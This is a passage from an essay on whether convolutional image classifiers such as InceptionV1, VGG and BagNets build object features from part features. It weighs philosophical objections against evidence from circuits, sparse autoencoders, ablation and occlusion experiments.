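Some philosophers doubt that matching can identify a network's parts at all. Räz objects that all such methods define a concept by a set of examples, which doesn't settle what the concept means. He also objects that Network Dissection picks the best label from a fixed list, and that label may still be wrong, as it was for the bullring unit. Bas van Fraassen called this the problem of the "bad lot".

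Räz's other worry is that the same region of an image usually fits several descriptions, which a longer list wouldn't change. Where people see an aeroplane, a unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz compares this with W. V. O. Quine's argument that observing when speakers use a word can't settle what it refers to. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a possible case in a unit that matched wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows, and paws in pictures of cats. These parts all tend to be at the bottom of the object, and the unit may respond to something they share that people have no word for.

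Räz suggests two partial remedies. The first is to combine methods that have different weaknesses and to trust a label more when they agree. The two tests by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues are a small example, since 24 of the 34 parts that passed the detection test also passed the human one. But both tests used photographs of the same kinds of object, so a description that fits wheels in one would probably fit them in the other. The second is to use synthetic images with labels for intermediate concepts, which could distinguish between descriptions that fit the same photographs. Someone could draw shiny tubes without wings, or wings without tubes, and see which activate the unit.

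Räz's objection weakens the readability premise more than the composition premise, because an aeroplane feature can be composed of features for parts even if someone has mislabelled one of those part features.

### Whether single units have contents

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that there is no good reason to think a network's units and layers represent particular aspects of the world. He accepts that inputs and outputs do, but argues that composing functions is different from composing meanings and can even lose meaning. On his view, if each layer represents anything, it represents the layer below, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting and not the orchard.

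Duede also considers the idea that representations are fully distributed. If every weight helps to represent every content, then only the whole function represents anything, and there are no separate parts to find. He argues that this idea can't support the belief that single units have definite contents, though he doesn't simply endorse it. Adding one training example, or just retraining the network, could change what every unit responds to, so any match between a unit and a concept would be an accident of that training run. He concludes that a network is at most a highly idealised model of its subject.

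The rotation experiment is evidence against the fully distributed picture. If contents were spread evenly over all the units, random mixtures of units should match about as many labels as single units do, but they matched far fewer. In a convolutional network with fixed weights, changing a weight in the fourth layer leaves the activations of the first three layers exactly as they were, so changing one weight does not change everything. A wheel feature may well sit in a different unit after each training run and still do the same job every time.

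Part-whole composition needs only representation in the functional sense, which Duede accepts that networks have. He could reply that a match between a unit and labelled wheels is only a correlation, which doesn't make the unit stand for wheels in the relational sense, but the network could still compose parts into wholes.

### Whether anyone can find the parts that matter

Nefdt (2020), in *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, raises a related problem about networks that process language. Semantic compositionality requires meaningful parts, and one has to be able to identify those parts to know what the whole means. He argues that people don't know which parts a deep network treats as meaningful, so they can't tell whether it works compositionally.

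Nefdt distinguishes three kinds of compositionality. A system has process compositionality if it builds wholes from meaningful parts by a systematic procedure. It has state compositionality if someone can divide the result into meaningful parts, however it came about, as one can take apart a finished jigsaw puzzle without knowing the order in which it was assembled. Outcome compositionality concerns only the output, which may look compositional even if the system manipulated symbols without regard to their meaning. Nefdt thinks most tests of networks measure outcome compositionality, which does not imply either of the other kinds.

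Part-whole composition in an image network corresponds most closely to process compositionality. Finding units for wheels and windows is at best evidence that a layer's state can be divided into meaningful parts. Given Nefdt's distinction, even a perfect match between units and labelled parts therefore wouldn't establish Humphreys's premise.

Nefdt suggests that his puzzle may not apply to vision, because recognising images need not be compositional even in people. But in a footnote he credits Zoltán Szabó with an argument that it might be compositional. People can interpret scenes they have never seen, and the best explanation may be that they combine the smallest parts they can interpret.

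Some of the difficulties he describes are less serious for the forward pass of an image classifier. He emphasises that training keeps changing the weights, which makes it hard to assign a stable meaning to any part, but the weights are fixed after training, and researchers can run the same network on as many images as they like. He also requires that people be able to identify the parts. They need to do this to know that a network is compositional, but the network can be compositional even if they cannot.

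Nefdt proposes looking for the parts either by removing components and observing the effect, or by training different networks on the same data and looking for structure they share. The comparison of AlexNet and VGG is a crude version of the second method, since part detectors improved in later layers of both. But averages over 105 parts don't show whether the two networks rely on the same parts, and even if both contain wheel detectors, they could use them differently.

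## Evidence from the weights that connect layers

One can check whether a network uses its wheel detector to recognise cars by looking at the weights from the detector to later units. A unit's weights and bias fully determine how it responds to the layer below, so the weights show which features the unit uses, where each feature matters, and whether it raises or lowers the unit's response. Pictures of a unit and matches with labelled parts do not contain this information.

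However, the weights are hard to interpret because, as Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a weight makes sense only to someone who understands the units it connects. Interpreting the weights after the first layer therefore still requires the methods of the last two sections, to work out what the lower units respond to.

A large weight can also have little effect. A weight of 2 from a unit whose activation rarely exceeds 0.1 rarely adds more than 0.2 to the sum, while a weight of 0.3 from a unit whose activation often reaches 5 often adds 1.5.

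### Circuits in InceptionV1

*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), is the best-known attempt to read weights in this way. It mostly studies InceptionV1, a network that starts with three ordinary convolutional layers. Each later layer, such as mixed3b or mixed4c, has parallel branches with filters of different sizes and joins their outputs.

Olah and colleagues call a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. They make three claims, which they call speculative: that features are the basic units of networks and people can understand them, that people can also understand circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The second claim is the closest to Humphreys's composition premise, but it is broader, because people might understand a connection that doesn't build a whole out of parts.

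### How curve detectors use smaller curves

Mixed3b, the fifth layer of the network, contains ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Most of their input comes from line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in the layer below.

The weights from an early curve detector to a full curve detector form a 5 by 5 grid. When the two prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. At each point along the curve, a small piece of curve in the right orientation raises the full detector's activation. When the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

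An invented example shows what such a pattern does. Suppose an early detector responds to small arches, and its weights to a unit for large arches are

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that a detector for upside-down arches has a weight of −1 wherever this grid has 1, and that the bias is −3. If the arch detector gives 1 at all five marked positions, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2. If it gives 1 at five positions in the middle column instead, only one of them has a positive weight, so the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and rectification sets it to zero. Upside-down arches at the five marked positions give −5 − 3 = −8, which also becomes zero. The large-arch unit responds to a whole using features for its pieces, and it stops responding when the pieces are in the wrong places.

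Real weights are graded and less tidy, but Olah and colleagues found this kind of pattern in every pair of early and full curve detectors with similar orientations. The pattern also rotates with the orientation that a unit responds to most strongly. If one detector's curves are turned 45 degrees from another's, its grid of weights looks like the other's grid turned by 45 degrees. Nobody imposed this symmetry on the weights, so it would be an odd coincidence if the units detected something other than curves.

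### Seven arguments about ten units

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

| Argument | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Build images that activate a unit strongly | The images reliably contain curves |
| Photographs | Collect ImageNet photographs at different levels of activation | Strong responses to curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones to imperfect or tilted curves |
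| Synthetic images | Draw curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | Responses only near the expected orientation, and no strong response to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Joint tuning | Rotate photographs that activate a unit | The response fades while that of the next unit in the family rises |
| Inputs | Read the weights into the units | The weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves |
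| Uses | Read the weights out of the units | Units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use them as expected |
| Rebuilding | Set all the weights by hand | The copies respond much as the originals do |

The four tests with images establish what the units respond to, so they support Humphreys's readability premise for this family. Only the weights going into the units, and the attempt to rebuild them, provide evidence about whether the network composes curves from smaller pieces. Olah and colleagues conclude that any other stimuli that activate the units must be rare or have weaker effects, though they don't claim to have excluded them all.

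*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studied one of the ten units by separating what raises its activation from what lowers it across ImageNet's validation photographs. Plain patches of colour had neither effect. Some photographs contained a curve that excited the unit in one place and a curve that inhibited it in another, as one would expect from the weights. In other photographs, excitation and inhibition seemed to come from the same region, which made these cases harder to interpret.

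### Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by writing the weights of a new network from their understanding of the old one, without copying or training them. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many units are rotated versions of one another, so a person has to understand far fewer separate patterns. The design runs from Gabor filters, which detect short stretches of edge, to crude line detectors, then to lines and small curves, and then to full curves.

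Cammarata and colleagues showed synthetic curves to the trained network and the artificial one, and found that the artificial units approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units did not reproduce the trained units' tolerance of different colours and textures, so they lack much of what makes the trained circuit work on photographs.

The philosopher Marcin Rabiza considers this a mechanistic explanation of the kind familiar from biology. His paper *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes three steps: break a system into functional parts, find the components that perform each function, and put the parts back together in a model. He uses Humphreys's phrase "epistemically relevant elements" for the components to be found. In his view, single units often don't qualify, but the curve circuit does. Ratti called the first two steps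 impossible for large models in cancer genomics, but researchers seem to have accomplished them for one small part of an image classifier.

The close match between the two networks does not by itself show that the decomposition accurately reflects how the trained circuit works, although Rabiza takes it to. Two networks can give the same outputs while computing them from different parts, as the example of brightness units built from rows or columns showed. The hand-built network proves that composing curves from lines and smaller curves is enough to produce roughly the right responses. The evidence that the trained network also does this is in its own weights, and the two results together are much more convincing than either alone.

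The philosopher Kathleen Creel thinks a map of components is of little use when the components are as tiny, simple and numerous as a network's neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers can map circuits and patterns of activation instead. This works for curves, where a single pattern repeated in many orientations explains a whole family. It is less clear whether it works for a layer full of features that have little in common.

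### Curves in other networks

*Curve Detectors*, a companion article, reports that every vision model the team explored in detail contains units that detect curves. *Zoom In* shows examples from AlexNet, VGG and a ResNet. Olah and colleagues call their evidence for similarity between networks anecdotal, and it mostly concerns features. Showing that the circuits are also similar would require finding the same features across several layers of each network and the same structure in the weights that connect them.

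A vision transformer is a more demanding comparison because it has no small filters that slide across the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a feature for the upper half of a curve in one of these networks. Features for colour contrast in the lowest layer combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors produce the more complex curve feature one layer later. This sequence closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. The paper also describes features that track position, such as one that is active on the left side of an object, and concludes that they supply other features with spatial information. In a convolutional filter, the position of each weight provides this information.

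### Two routes to a dog's head

The evidence from curves leaves open the harder question of whether the network composes features for objects. A unit that appears to detect dog heads might instead detect snouts over a large receptive field, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah raises both possibilities for a unit in mixed4b. An image optimised to activate the unit suggested that it prefers a snout, eyes and fur in a particular overall arrangement.

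The weights contain more structure than a texture detector would need. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit across four layers with two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Units in each pathway excite later units for the same direction and inhibit those for the opposite direction. A unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Finally, the two pathways feed units that respond to heads facing either way.

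In a simplified version, let l and r be the evidence for a head facing left and right. The two pathways and the unit H that joins them compute

L = ReLU(l − r)
R = ReLU(r − l)
H = ReLU(L + R)

H is 1 if only one kind of head is present and 0 if both are equally present, because the pathways then cancel each other. The formula reduces to |l − r|, which is "exclusive or" when l and r are 0 or 1. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some properties of this kind. It also has more direct routes from parts of heads to the final units, which bypass the two pathways.

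They find the circuit striking because an easier solution was available. A unit could have recognised dogs in any pose, without two pathways, by responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts regardless of their positions. The last step is also selective. The weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

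This is good evidence of part-whole composition at the level of objects. But it comes from a single circuit, which Olah and colleagues chose because it seemed particularly interesting. In 2020 they still planned to test their account of it by editing the weights. Olah's slides report one such edit, which removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks and caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

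### From a car unit to superposition

The toy car unit C has a real counterpart in mixed4c, which draws on features for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. It responds to windows at the top of its input region and wheels at the bottom. This arrangement is visible in the weights, so we can distinguish the unit from one that ignores arrangement without finding a photograph of an upside-down car.

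In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it lets a network use fewer units, because a later layer can recover both features if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

A small example shows how four features can fit into three units. Let each unit respond to one breed of dog, and let a car add 1 to all three:

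| What the image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Breed 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Breed 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit that computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 2) gives 1 for the car and 0 for any single dog. Another unit that computes ReLU(u₁ − u₂ − u₃) gives 1 for breed 1 and 0 for the car. The scheme fails if all three breeds appear together, because the activations are then the same as for a car. Real layers have hundreds of units, so they can represent far more features this way. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

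Superposition makes weights easy to misread. The later unit that adds up the three units detects cars, but someone who had looked at the three separately would label them as dog detectors and conclude that the later unit detects several dogs at once.

Superposition would also explain polysemantic units. InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't responding to something these have in common, because its optimised images contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If a unit that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between features, so nobody can interpret it as the strength of any one of them.

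The car circuit is evidence that the network learned to separate cars from dogs before mixing them, because a clean car unit exists one layer earlier. It also modestly supports Humphreys's later view that networks distribute representations over many units. In the layer where the mixing occurs, this distribution hides a car feature that is plainly composed of windows and wheels.

### Steps that don't build wholes from parts

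Even where people can read the weights, a step from one layer to the next is often not a step from parts to a whole. InceptionV1 contains at least five kinds of step:

| Kind of step | Example | Part-whole composition? |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging pieces | Curves from smaller curves, cars from windows and wheels | Yes |
| Joining alternatives | Dog heads facing either way from left-facing and right-facing heads | No |
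| Excluding | Units for black-and-white areas, whose large weights from colour detectors are almost all negative | No |
| Combining clues | Object boundaries from changes in colour and in fineness of detail | No |
| Passing on | The car feature as it spreads over dog units | No |

All five kinds of step are functional composition, and people can follow all of them, but only one combines parts into a whole, as the textbook account describes. A left-facing head is not a part of a head, for example, and red is not a part of greyness. Humphreys's premise that each layer's representations consist of representations from the layer below blurs the difference between functional composition and building wholes from parts.

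The clues that later boundary detectors use include high-low frequency detectors, a feature that Olah and colleagues didn't expect. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Like curve detectors, they come in families with different orientations.

These units are close to the test case Humphreys asked for, except that InceptionV1 learned from human labels. The new concept is also modest, since a sentence of ordinary words can explain it. If this is conceptual emergence at all, it is a mild form that is compatible with a readable circuit.

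### What the circuits leave out

Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller weights whose role they don't understand. The layer below the curve detectors has 256 units, so a 5 by 5 filter on top of it has 6,400 weights. A diagram of the connections from 20 of those units includes 500 weights and omits 5,900. If each omitted connection added just 0.001 to the sum, together they would add 5.9, more than the five small arches add in the invented example. In practice, many of them probably cancel out or are inactive. The hand-built copy suggests that the omitted weights matter little for simple synthetic curves, but its failure with colours and textures suggests that some of them matter for photographs.

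The published 5 by 5 grids also only approximate the network's own weights. In InceptionV1, many filters work in two steps. A 1 by 1 filter first mixes the lower units into fewer channels and rectifies the result, and then a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 filter combines these channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which would describe the two steps exactly only if there were no rectification between them.

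Suppose a unit receives ReLU(a − b) + c. Multiplying out the weights ignores the ReLU and gives a − b + c, in which b appears to inhibit the unit. If a is 0 while b and c are both 1, this expression gives 0, but the unit actually receives 1, because the ReLU sets the negative value to 0 before c is added. The multiplied weights therefore show the effect a lower feature can have, which is sometimes larger than its actual effect on a given input.

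The most serious limit of this evidence is that it covers only part of the network. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. These figures are the team's own judgements, and they concern units, not the connections between them. The same slides also say that no human being understands any non-trivial network. In the first five layers, where coverage is best, the most complex features are mainly curves, textures, boundaries and a few crude detectors for eyes and small heads. The textbook account is therefore best supported for its early steps, from edges to shapes, while the evidence for the steps from parts to objects comes from a handful of selected circuits.

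### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

If superposition hides features in mixtures of units, one remedy is to search for the mixtures. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x at one position in a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and the number in front of it measures how active that feature is. The dictionary contains more directions than there are units. Training minimizes the difference between x and its reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the feature activations. This second term is a penalty that keeps most features inactive most of the time.

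The three-unit example shows why the penalty helps. When a car appears, the activations are 1, 1 and 1. The autoencoder could represent them as three dogs, with feature activations that add up to 3. If its dictionary also has a car direction of length 1, it can represent them with that feature alone, at an activation of √3, or about 1.73. The second representation is just as accurate and has a lower penalty.

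Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's first five layers, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as units. The original ten curve detectors left gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton found additional curve features that filled several of these gaps and had no dedicated unit. In the second layer, she also found a clear detector for gradual changes in brightness. Olah's team had been unable to categorise the unit most involved in it.

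The team was also puzzled by a unit in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder mainly split it into one feature for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The feature for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

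Gorton first trained a separate autoencoder on each branch she studied, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. When she later trained one on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Studying one branch at a time must therefore miss some features. She presents her results as examples she thinks are representative and doesn't attempt a systematic count.

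### One curve feature or many

More recently, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether separate directions are the right thing to look for. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions that switch on together. When they applied this method to InceptionV1's curves, one block stayed active for every orientation. They interpret the ten units and Gorton's additional features as slices of a single continuous curve feature, where the position within the feature represents the curve's orientation.

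They gave this block 16 dimensions and showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation θ. The block's contribution to the activations was approximately

m(θ) = sum over k = 1, 2, 3 of (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ)

where the aₖ and bₖ are fixed directions. The term with k = 1 accounts for 59% of the variation and repeats only after a full turn, so it distinguishes an arch from an upside-down arch. The term with k = 2 accounts for 18% and repeats every 180 degrees, so it can't. The third adds another 12%. This could explain why Olah's team found some units that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down: they would depend on the second term.

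In a test on artificial data with known factors, the block methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each factor, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The comparison somewhat favours blocks, because Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same model of continuous features that motivated their method. For InceptionV1, the main evidence is that a single block neatly tracks all the orientations.

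If they are right, the number of parts a network contains depends on how one describes it. The same layer can be described as having ten curve units, a larger number of sparse curve features, or one curve feature with an adjustable orientation. Under each description, the weights still combine small curves into large ones, so the network remains compositional, but the number of features in a layer that are composed of parts becomes rather arbitrary.

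### Tracing features from layer to layer

To show how a layer's features come about, one needs dictionaries for two adjacent layers and the weights between them, not just a better dictionary for one layer. The weight between two directions is the combined effect of all the weights between the units that make them up. In the three-unit example, a later unit that adds up all three has a weight of 1 on each breed of dog and √3 on the car direction, so its strongest input is the car feature.

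Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to layers mixed4a through mixed4e, where superposition is common and objects begin to appear. His autoencoders keep exactly 32 features active at a time instead of using a sparsity penalty. To trace a connection, he removed the activation pattern closest to a feature in one layer, found the pattern in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature most similar to that pattern.

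In Bozoukov's main example, features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b lead to a feature for animals' faces in mixed4c. This leads to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit because it joins two directions. The second doesn't fit the idea that layers combine parts into wholes, because a face is not a part of a leg. More plausibly, the face is evidence that an animal is present, which makes it more likely that a nearby shape is a leg. Bozoukov also found that features in mixed4b and mixed4c are very similar, and compared their connection to copying.

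His procedure follows only the largest change at each step, so it would miss a feature that depends on many weaker inputs. It also doesn't record where the lower feature has to be, so it can't show that the upper feature is a whole with arranged parts.

Other methods automate the search over many layers. Kowal and colleagues (2024) built a Visual Concept Connectome, a graph of concepts across a network. Their program groups similar activations within each layer into concepts and uses gradients to estimate how strongly each concept influences those in later layers. Rajaram and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few example images of a concept and trace which units in successive layers depend on one another. Such graphs reduce the problem of selected examples because a program draws the connections without a researcher first picking the interesting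 ones. But an edge from "wheel" to "car" with a single strength would be the same whether the wheel had to be at the bottom or could be anywhere.

Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports what share of a layer's computation the features and circuits account for, and the count of 3,000 units on Olah's slides doesn't show it either. One could measure the share by keeping only the connections in a proposed circuit, running the network on ordinary photographs, and checking how much of the original variation in a unit's activation the circuit reproduces. A circuit that reproduced 90% of a dog-head unit's variation from eyes, snouts and fur in the right positions would be strong evidence for composition. If it reproduced only 20%, the diagram could still be accurate, but it would leave out most of what makes the unit respond.

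## Evidence from disabling units and altering images

A weight shows what one unit can contribute to another. To measure what a unit actually contributes to the final classification, researchers switch it off (ablation) and see which categories the network then gets wrong. They can also leave the network unchanged and cover, scramble or repaint parts of the image. Ablation tests whether a classifier depends on features for parts. Altered images can also test whether it depends on how those parts are arranged, and part-whole composition requires both kinds of dependence.

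### Switching off units for snow and trees

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first applied Network Dissection, using a second network to outline the concepts. In the 512-unit last convolutional layer, they found units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part.

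They then forced units to output zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger sets gave the following results:

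| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 categories (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for the other categories. Removing a category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

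The middle row also helps explain an earlier disagreement. One ablation paper suggested that units highly selective for a category may harm a network's performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that such units are crucial for recognising specific categories, and that the two findings are compatible. Removing the ski-resort units hardly changes average accuracy over 365 categories. Some units do reduce accuracy, however. When *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a tenth or a quarter of the filters in individual layers of a 19-layer VGG network, accuracy sometimes rose, and the effect differed between categories.

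Snow and trees are parts of a ski resort, so the experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that the classifier uses its features for parts, which matching units to labels can't show. They also found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many categories, as one would expect if different categories share parts.

A classifier that only added up evidence for snow, mountains, houses and trees, regardless of where they appeared, would lose accuracy in the same way. VGG's final layers have separate weights for each position, so they could use the arrangement of objects, but ablating whole units doesn't show whether they do. The experiment also tests only the step from objects to scenes. Detectors for parts of objects were most numerous two layers earlier, where units matched 25 kinds of part. To test whether the network builds its object detectors from part detectors,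 one would have to switch off the part detectors and see whether the object detectors stop responding.

### Searching for separable subtasks

Ablating single units can miss a computation that many units share. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) therefore searched the weights of networks that have to combine two subtasks, to test whether the networks carry out each subtask in a separate set of weights, a property they call structural compositionality.

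Their networks solved odd-one-out puzzles, in which three of four images follow a rule and one breaks it. In one puzzle, the rule is that one shape must be inside another and also touch it, so the two subtasks are checking "inside" and checking "contact". The other puzzles combine one of these checks with the number of shapes. For the "inside" check, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a network on the full rule, then freeze its weights.
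2. Give each weight a switch that is either on or off. Train the switches so that the remaining weights solve puzzles that depend only on "inside", with a penalty for every switch left on.
3. Test this subnetwork on puzzles where the odd image fails only "inside", and on puzzles where it fails only "contact".
4. Reverse all the switches, which removes the subnetwork and keeps the rest, and repeat both tests.

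If the network handles the subtasks separately, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" than on "contact", and the rest of the network should do the opposite. If the network has learned only a template for the whole rule, neither part should do better on one subtask than on the other.

In ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, every subnetwork did better on its own subtask. Removing the subnetworks gave a more mixed result:

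| Rule | Subnetwork removed | Did its own subtask suffer more than the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No clear difference |
| Inside and contact | Contact | No clear difference |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes |
| Inside and number | Number | Yes |
| Contact and number | Contact | Yes |
| Contact and number | Number | No clear difference |

The removal test gives stronger evidence than the search, because a search through enough random weights can find a subnetwork for a task that the network never learned. Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and again found subnetworks that did one subtask better than the other. But removing those subnetworks from an untrained ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to chance on both subtasks.

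The three positive results are therefore evidence that training can keep two computations apart even when it isn't designed to. The results are somewhat favorable to that conclusion, though, because the researchers chose the search settings to make the difference after removal as large as possible on a separate set of puzzles. In a wider version of ResNet-50, the difference was statistically significant in only two of six cases. The vision transformers the researchers tried never learned the puzzles well enough for the test.

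"Inside" and "contact" are conditions on a scene, not parts of an object, so these results bear only indirectly on Humphreys's composition premise. Failing the test doesn't count against part-whole composition, because window and wheel detectors probably share many edge detectors. Removing those would damage both, even if a later unit combined windows and wheels exactly as the car unit C does.

### Covering part of an image

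Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active unit in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The feature that produces the strongest response in a layer therefore may not be the one that most affects the label.

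They also tested whether the network responds to the same part in the same way in different animals. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and noted which activations in a layer rose and which fell. They then scored how much these changes differed between each pair of dogs, so lower scores mean more consistent changes.

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
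|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random places | 0.107 | 0.073 |

Covering an eye changed layer 5 in much the same way for each dog, which suggests that this layer represents eyes as such. The difference nearly vanished in layer 7, perhaps because the last layers distinguish breeds. The test used only five dogs, too few to support many further conclusions.

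Covering a part has the same weakness as a test as switching off a unit. The probability of "Pomeranian" would fall even if the network merely added up evidence from the face, the fur and the legs. So the sudden failures on half-hidden objects that worried Humphreys don't show whether networks compose parts.

### Classifying by adding up small patches

The most direct challenge to the last step of the textbook account is a network that can't use arrangement but still classifies well. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that no receptive field is wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. They call these networks BagNets, after an older family of methods that counted local features and ignored their positions.

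A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small patch p of the image. Its score for category c, before soft-max, is

s = (1/N) × [w · φ(p₁) + w · φ(p₂) + … + w · φ(p_N)]

where φ(p) is the list of features for a patch, w is the list of weights for the category, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and N is the number of patches. Changing the order of the patches changes only the order of the terms, so the score stays the same. A picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, as Brendel and Bethge point out.

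BagNets using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, ranked the correct label among their top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, which is about as good as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, they reached 87.6%, whereas earlier methods that counted local features had reached at most 75%. BagNets sometimes used evidence outside the object. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

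BagNets show that local evidence is enough for a high score on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge made several comparisons to test whether ordinary networks also work this way. In one, they scrambled photographs in a way that roughly preserved the local features VGG detects but destroyed the overall shape. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but VGG's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

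Another comparison tests whether distant parts of the image affect the score independently. For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide, covering several places more than q pixels apart lowers the score by exactly the sum of the reductions from covering each one alone. Brendel and Bethge covered a quarter of the image, first one square at a time and then all at once, and measured how closely the two results agreed. In VGG, squares more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

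Interaction is not the same as dependence on arrangement, however, as the toy units show. Take an ordinary car with its window above its wheel, and compare the car unit C with the similar unit that ignores arrangement and with a plain sum of the four detectors:

| What someone covers | Fall in C | Fall in the unit that ignores arrangement | Fall in the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window | 1 | 1 | 1 |
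| The wheel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the first two units, the separate falls add up to 2 but the joint fall is 1, so the window and the wheel interact in both. Only one of these units depends on which part is on top. Strong interactions in deeper networks therefore do not show whether those networks use arrangement, while weak interactions in VGG suggest that its final steps roughly add up evidence.

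If so, the textbook account fails at its last step, because the network doesn't build the object from arranged parts. The earlier steps can still be compositional. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels is large enough for a bird's beak or an animal's eye, and a BagNet could compose these from edges and curves in the right places before it adds up the evidence.

### Whether aggregation would help a claim of emergence

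Aggregation weakens the case for emergence under Mill's and Wimsatt's definitions, even though it removes the composition that Humphreys used to argue against emergence. A BagNet's score is a clear example of what Mill called the composition of causes, because well-separated regions contribute the same amounts together as they do separately. The score is also close to aggregative in Wimsatt's sense if one treats whole patches as the parts.

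Humphreys would no longer be able to appeal to construction from parts, but his conclusion could still stand, because averaging local evidence dispels the impression of emergence at least as well.

### Shape against texture

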